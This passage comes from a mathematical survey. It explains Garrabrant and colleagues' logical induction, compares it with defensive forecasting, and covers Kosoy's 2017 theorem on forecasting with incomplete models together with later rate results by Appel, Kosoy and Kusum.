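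To handle every polynomial-time trader, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one. In a simple sum, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains, so each trader gets a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of 5 dollars and is already down 3 dollars in some remaining world. If today's trade could lose another 4 dollars there, the budget rule halves the trade so that it loses at most the 2 dollars left. If different worlds require different reductions, the rule applies the largest. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget never restricts it.

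The algorithm lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping any program that exceeds its time limit. It then combines the traders, adding trader number k on day k. The combination includes one copy of that trader for each whole-dollar budget b, with its trades multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combination can therefore lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2 dollars. If any one trader exploited the market, its scaled gains would still grow without limit and eventually exceed those 2 dollars by any amount, so the combination would exploit the market too. But the market maker sets prices so that the combination gains less than 1 dollar in total, and therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

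The same figures show that the protection is loose. Any one trader's scaled gains must stay below 3 dollars, so trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. That limit is about 98,000 dollars for the tenth trader on the list with a budget of 5 dollars.

### The same argument as defensive forecasting

The market maker corresponds to Forecaster, and its pricing step essentially applies the 2005 theorem. With one statement, any price that the pricing map leaves unchanged must fall under one of the three cases in Takemura's proof. With several statements, the map is the one that Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues used.

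| | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor | Skeptic, with one announced strategy | A weighted sum of all polynomial-time traders |
| What the bettor reveals first | A stake for each possible forecast | An order for each possible list of prices |
| Choice of price | A root of the stake function, or a fixed point when there are several outcomes | A fraction close to a fixed point |
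| Bettor's gain in round n | At most zero | At most 2⁻ⁿ dollars |
| Outcome | Reality announces it in the same round | A proof arrives later, or never |

The weighted sum has a precedent in Skeptic's division of his money among accounts, but its scope is new. Levin's ideal forecaster could pass every test but was not computable. A logical inductor is computable, and no trader in a very large class can exploit it.

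Most of the extra work comes from outcomes that arrive late. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and 1,000. It would gain on every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The traders in the paper's proofs therefore track their open positions and often hold no more than one unsettled share in total.

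Garrabrant and colleagues did not make this comparison. In discussing related work, they credit the betting arguments of de Finetti and others, as well as Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm. They cite nothing by Shafer, Vovk or Foster, and they cite Levin for a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, not for his 1976 work. In later online discussion, a reader suggested that defensive forecasting deserved mention as a historical precursor. That seems right for the pricing step, but the 2005 paper has no counterpart to the valuation across worlds or the budgets that depend on it.

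### A sentence about its own price

The closest parallel between the two theories is a sentence that refers to its own price. Let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, provides such sentences. When p is 0.5, the truth of χₙ is determined by the same rule that Dawid's Reality uses to choose outcomes.

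Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to p. If the price were below p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on all of those days, so a trader could buy at those prices and collect a dollar per share once the proofs arrived. If the price were above p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could sell. Both traders can be continuous, since they can reduce their orders smoothly to zero as the price approaches p.

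The prices must also fall on the two sides of p in the right proportions. If p = 0.8, a price just below 0.8 makes the sentence true, with an error of about +0.2, and a price just above 0.8 makes it false, with an error of about −0.8. The errors cancel if the price is below 0.8 on 80% of days, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. A trader whose orders vary continuously cannot exploit the tiny gap between the two prices, as with the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 in the earlier game.

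This example also shows why Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If the orders jumped from buying to selling at p, the market maker would have no safe price, as in Dawid's case.

Continuity alone would not protect the market from a trader with enough time to compute the day's price in advance. Such a trader could check whether the price was above or below p, then place a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the announced price. If a logical inductor's prices could be calculated in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could use this strategy, so no logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations can calculate its prices in polynomial time.

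Svozil's *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves a similar pair of results for ordinary asset prices. For any computable trader that gives exact orders, there is a computable price path on which it never gains. Conversely, for any computable price path that moves at every step, some computable trader gains at every step. The parallel is loose because Svozil's traders profit from price changes, not from proofs.

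### Learning ahead of the proofs

The main attraction of logical induction is that its prices can become accurate long before the statements are proved. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which are theorems. By Garrabrant and colleagues' provability induction theorem, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If all the statements are refutable instead, the price tends to 0.

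A very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program for long enough proves it. If the market kept pricing such statements below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, and then buy another. The trader would earn at least 10 cents on each share and never have more than one at risk. The market must therefore come to price the nth statement near 1 by day n, even if the program takes a billion times longer to finish.

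Some sequences have no pattern that a polynomial-time trader can find. The digits of π at extremely distant positions are probably an example. If about 10% of the statements "this digit is a 7" are true in every subsequence that a trader could pick out, the price on day n tends to 10%. Otherwise, a trader could profit on average by buying when the price was too low or selling when it was too high.

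Calibration is harder to guarantee. The theorem concerns a sequence of statements that the theory can prove or refute. Each statement whose price on its own day lies between a and b gets a weight, which varies continuously near the edges of that range, like the bands in defensive forecasting. If the total weight is infinite and the weighted share of true statements converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the share doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it has a limit point in that range. The share then returns to the range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often, but it may spend long periods far away.

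Reasonable prices can look badly calibrated most of the time, even when no quick method could have improved them. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. Each group has its own distant digit of π, and all its statements are true if that digit is even. A price of 50% is reasonable for each statement until someone computes the digit. If the first three groups are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true. If the next group of 10,000 is false, the figure drops to 9%.

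The problem goes away if the weights pick out statements so far apart that a computer can settle each one before the next comes up. Feedback is then as prompt as in the original game, and the weighted average error tends to zero even if the frequencies don't converge. But the theorem gives no rate, whereas K29 keeps its accumulated error within √n after each round n.

### What the guarantee leaves out

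Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical. It simulates more and more traders each day and finds prices by brute force. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal but uncomputable method of predicting observations, rather than with methods meant for use. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add that how the algorithm updates its prices is not very transparent.

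Faster computers would not solve the problem of slow convergence. For a theory that can describe computations, no computable function can give, for every theorem and every level below 1 (such as 0.99), a day by which the theorem's price will have risen above that level for good. With such a function, we could test whether any statement φ was a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a day when the price was still too low after the deadline for some level. If φ has no proof, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search would eventually succeed. One of the searches would therefore always finish, which is impossible because logicians have shown that no program can decide provability in such a theory.

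A logical inductor also never becomes certain of some general truths, even when it handles every instance well. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction provable in f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it (assuming they are consistent). Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can become certain of every true generalisation while also meeting weak forms of coherence and open-mindedness.

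A user interested in one conjecture cannot make the algorithm concentrate on related statements, because it has no procedure for choosing which statements to work on. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) discusses logical induction alongside the boundedly rational inductive agent, a market design in which traders bid for each decision problem and the highest bidder makes the choice. The paper interprets the guarantees of both systems as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that prices leave no easy profits.

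Despite these limits, the criterion remains a standard reference for reasoning about unproved statements. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies it to programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. A logical inductor could instead assign a price to the statement "the other program cooperates" and revise that price while the search for a proof continued.

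## Forecasting with incomplete models, 2017: learning the regular part of an environment

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a set of hypotheses, each a probability measure over everything that might happen, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the true process is among them, the forecasts approach the true probabilities. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that this condition is often unrealistic. A forecaster always needs more computing time than any of its hypotheses, so the environment would have to be simpler than the forecaster. Methods that assume nothing about the data avoid the problem, but their guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts.

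Kosoy lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. In the paper's main example, the observations are bits numbered from 0, and each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The even-numbered bits may be anything. A good forecaster should learn the copying rule even if the even-numbered bits are too complicated to predict.

Bayesian forecasters can miss such a rule. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the free bits are fair coin tosses and every copied bit matches. Under the second, the free bits are always 1 and each copied bit is 1 with probability 0.8. If the actual sequence is all ones, each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. The odds in favour of the second therefore grow by a factor of 1.6 with each pair, and by a factor of about 12,000 after 20 pairs. The forecaster ends up giving the copied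 bits a probability of about 0.8, although the rule never fails. A gambler who bet only on the copied bits would gain about 0.2 per ticket forever.

A larger set of hypotheses does not always help. Solomonoff's ideal predictor combines all computable hypotheses, but Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane found a sequence that obeys the copying rule and from which the predictor fails to learn it. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, they used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free bits. The predictor then gives infinitely many copied bits a probability that stays below 1 by a fixed margin. A normalised version of the predictor does learn the rule.

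### The theorem

An incomplete model is a convex set M of probability measures over infinite sequences. Convex means that any weighted average of two measures in M is also in M. For the copying rule, M contains every measure under which the rule holds with probability 1, whatever probabilities that measure assigns to the free bits.

After each history of n observations, the forecaster announces a measure Fₙ over the infinite sequences that begin with that history. The model M also needs updating. When each observation has finitely many possible values, the updated model Mₙ can consist of the measures in M that give the history a positive probability, each conditioned on the history, together with the limits of these conditioned measures.

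Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models there is a single forecaster with the following property. If the true process μ belongs to a model M in the collection, then with μ-probability 1

dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest measure in the updated model. A process may satisfy several models at once, and the forecasts then converge to all of them. The process may also react to the forecasts. If Dawid's Reality chose the free bits, the forecasts of those bits would be poor, but the forecaster would still learn the copying rule.

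The distance is a version of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance:

d(μ, ν) = the largest value of E_μ[f] − E_ν[f],

where f ranges over functions of the sequence whose maximum size and steepest slope add up to at most 1. In betting terms, f is a payoff that changes only gradually between similar sequences, and d is the largest disagreement between μ and ν about the fair price of such a payoff.

The slope of f depends on the distance between sequences. In the copying example, Kosoy sets the distance at step n between sequences that first differ at bit m to 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. A difference in the next bit counts as 1, one that starts a bit later counts as 1/2, and so on. The factor 2ⁿ rescales the distance at each step so that differences in the near future still count. Without it, the theorem would be empty. After 20 bits, all sequences that share the observed history would lie within about a millionth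 of each other, so any two forecasts consistent with the past would look almost identical, however bad they were.

For any fixed number of pairs ahead, the forecaster's probability that the copying rule will hold that far ahead tends to 1. This is weaker than merging of opinions, the convergence that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved for Bayesian forecasters in 1962. Their result uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event, including events in the infinitely distant future.

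For example, Kosoy's theorem does not rule out a forecaster that, after seeing n bits, always predicts that the rule will hold up to bit 2n and fail once just after that. The forecaster's Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance from the model is below 2⁻ⁿ, so it tends to zero as n grows. But the forecaster is always certain that the rule will eventually fail, so the total variation distance stays at 1.

### Prices at which a bet cannot win

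The proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecaster, in the role of Skeptic or of the traders in logical induction. A bet β specifies a payoff for each infinite sequence x, and this payoff may vary continuously with the forecast F. The gambler receives the payoff minus its expected value under the forecast:

β(F, x) − E_F[β(F, x′)],

where x′ is a random sequence drawn from F. The bet is therefore fair at the forecaster's own probabilities.

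For every bet, some forecast leaves the gambler no chance of a gain. To prove this, Kosoy maps each forecast F to the set of all measures concentrated on the sequences where β(F, x) is largest. The Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to maps that send a point to a convex set, implies that some forecast belongs to the set it is mapped to. Under that forecast, the expected payoff equals the largest possible payoff, so the gambler can at best break even.

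With a single binary outcome, this reduces to the 2005 theorem. In each of the three cases of Takemura's proof, the forecast Forecaster announces belongs to its own set.

Kosoy then extends the result from one gambler to countably many. A forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler's possible gains stay bounded on every sequence where the possible losses stay bounded. For any countable family of gamblers, one forecaster dominates them all. To prove this, Kosoy uses budgets and shrinking weights to combine the family into a single gambler who can never lose more than π⁴/36 (about 2.7).

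### From a wrong forecast to a profitable bet

It remains to find gamblers who would profit if the forecasts stayed away from a true model. The Hahn-Banach theorem, which separates a point from a convex set much as a straight line can in the plane, supplies their bets. Suppose the forecast F is at distance r from the updated model, and r exceeds some tolerance ε. There is then a payoff f of size at most r − ε such that

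E_ν[f] − E_F[f] ≥ ½(r − ε)r

for every measure ν in the updated model. The gambler can expect a profit without knowing which of these measures is the true one. If r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the expected profit is at least 0.1.

In another of Kosoy's examples, a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, but with probability 0.3 it ignores the real state and reports a value at random, so each value has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the process behind the sensor. If a forecaster gives the value 0 a probability of only 0.04, a gambler can buy a ticket for 0.04 that is worth at least 0.1 on average.

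Convexity is essential here. Suppose a model specified only that the probability of the next bit being 1 was either 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.5 would violate the model, but any bet at that price that won if the bit was 1 would lose if it was 0.

The bets must also vary continuously with the forecast for the fixed-point argument to work. Kosoy uses a further theorem to choose bets that do this and that shrink to zero as the forecast comes within ε of the model.

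A bet with a positive expected profit can still lose, so the last step needs some probability theory. Kosoy calls a strategy prudent if every bet's expected profit is at least a fixed fraction α of the gap between that bet's best and worst payoffs. The ticket in the sensor example has an expected profit of at least 0.06 and a gap of 1, so α can be 0.06. The gambler also limits how much is at stake at once by placing a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from earlier bets differ by at most 1.

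The size of a bet is the gap between its best and worst payoffs. Once the sizes of a prudent gambler's bets add up to l, the expected profit is at least αl. After suitable scaling, the chance that the profit is below αl − l^(3/4) is at most exp(−√l/18). With α = 0.2 and l = 10,000, the expected profit is at least 2,000, and the chance of making less than 1,000 is at most about 0.4%.

These chances shrink so fast that, with probability 1, only finitely many such shortfalls occur. The gambler's profit would therefore grow without limit if the sizes added up to infinity. Dominance rules this out, so the sum is finite and the sizes tend to zero. Earlier bets are then almost settled, and the gambler eventually bets in every round.

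A bet's expected profit cannot exceed its size, so ½(r − ε)r cannot stay above any positive number, and the distance between the forecasts and the model ends up at most ε or arbitrarily close to ε. Kosoy includes a gambler for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so this distance tends to zero. Each model needs only countably many gamblers, so one forecaster can dominate the gamblers for all the models.

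### Earlier methods and sleeping experts

Kosoy describes the method as a generalisation of logical induction, and one corollary as the analogue of the 2005 theorem, a connection Garrabrant and colleagues had not made. Kosoy's forecasts cover whole infinite sequences, while the 2005 paper gives a single probability for the next binary outcome. Kosoy needs prudent betting because the observations may be random, whereas the outcomes in logical induction are proofs. A trader who buys underpriced theorems is sure to profit eventually, but a gambler with a correct model of a random process has no such guarantee.

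For next-bit forecasts, the copying example belongs to an older setting called sleeping experts, which Yoav Freund and colleagues introduced in 1997. A sleeping expert predicts in some rounds and abstains in others, and a forecaster has to do well compared with each expert in the rounds when that expert predicts. An expert that uses the copying rule would predict only the odd-numbered bits.

An incomplete model can also predict only some properties of an observation. For example, if the possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model may specify only that the next value is odd. The sensor model applies in every round but never gives exact probabilities. Kosoy's forecasts also extend beyond the next observation, which the usual guarantees for sleeping experts do not cover.

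The theorem has two large gaps. Kosoy deliberately ignores how much computation a forecaster needs and proves only that a suitable one exists, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm, though a slow one. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so the forecaster could take arbitrarily long to learn the copying rule.

### Later work, 2025 and 2026

Kosoy is the only author named on the 2017 paper, though some accounts credit the result to Kosoy and Alexander Appel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), also names only Kosoy. Appel is a co-author of a later paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), which cites the 2017 paper as Kosoy's alone.

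Appel and Kosoy give a rate for finite collections of models. In their setting, an agent chooses an action in each round, and each model assigns every action a convex set of probability measures over outcomes. Their estimator is a prediction market with one bettor per model, and it sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. It finds these odds by minimising a convex function rather than by searching for a fixed point.

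If there are N models, each model's bettor starts with 1/(2N) of the total wealth, so its share can grow by a factor of at most 2N, which limits how much it can win from bad odds. The error is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error relative to any true model is at most ln(2N/δ). For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12.2, regardless of the number of rounds.

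Odds can satisfy a true model and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model specifies only that an action's average reward is at least 0.7. Odds that imply an average of 0.9 satisfy the model even if the true average is 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the odds overstate the reward.

Kusum proves a rate for a version of Solomonoff's predictor that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised source of information about programs that may also consult it. The models here set computable lower and upper limits on the probability of each next bit. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any that break these limits to the nearest permitted value. In the copying example, this hypothesis does as well as the predictor on the free bits and better on the copied ones. Because of the oracle, the predictor already accounts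 for this hypothesis, so it can do worse than the hypothesis by only a limited amount.

If dₜ is the distance from the forecast at step t to the permitted range, the expected sum of the dₜ² is at most ½(K + C) ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the expected sum is at most about 35, and the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. The predictor uses a reflective oracle, so it is still an ideal predictor rather than a practical one.

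*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies how much computation a related decision problem requires. In each round, a learner picks an action, and an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The learner's regret is how much less reward it gets than someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. When the actions and outcomes each form a ball and linear equations connect each action to its average outcome, a polynomial-time algorithm keeps the regret over T rounds to about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.
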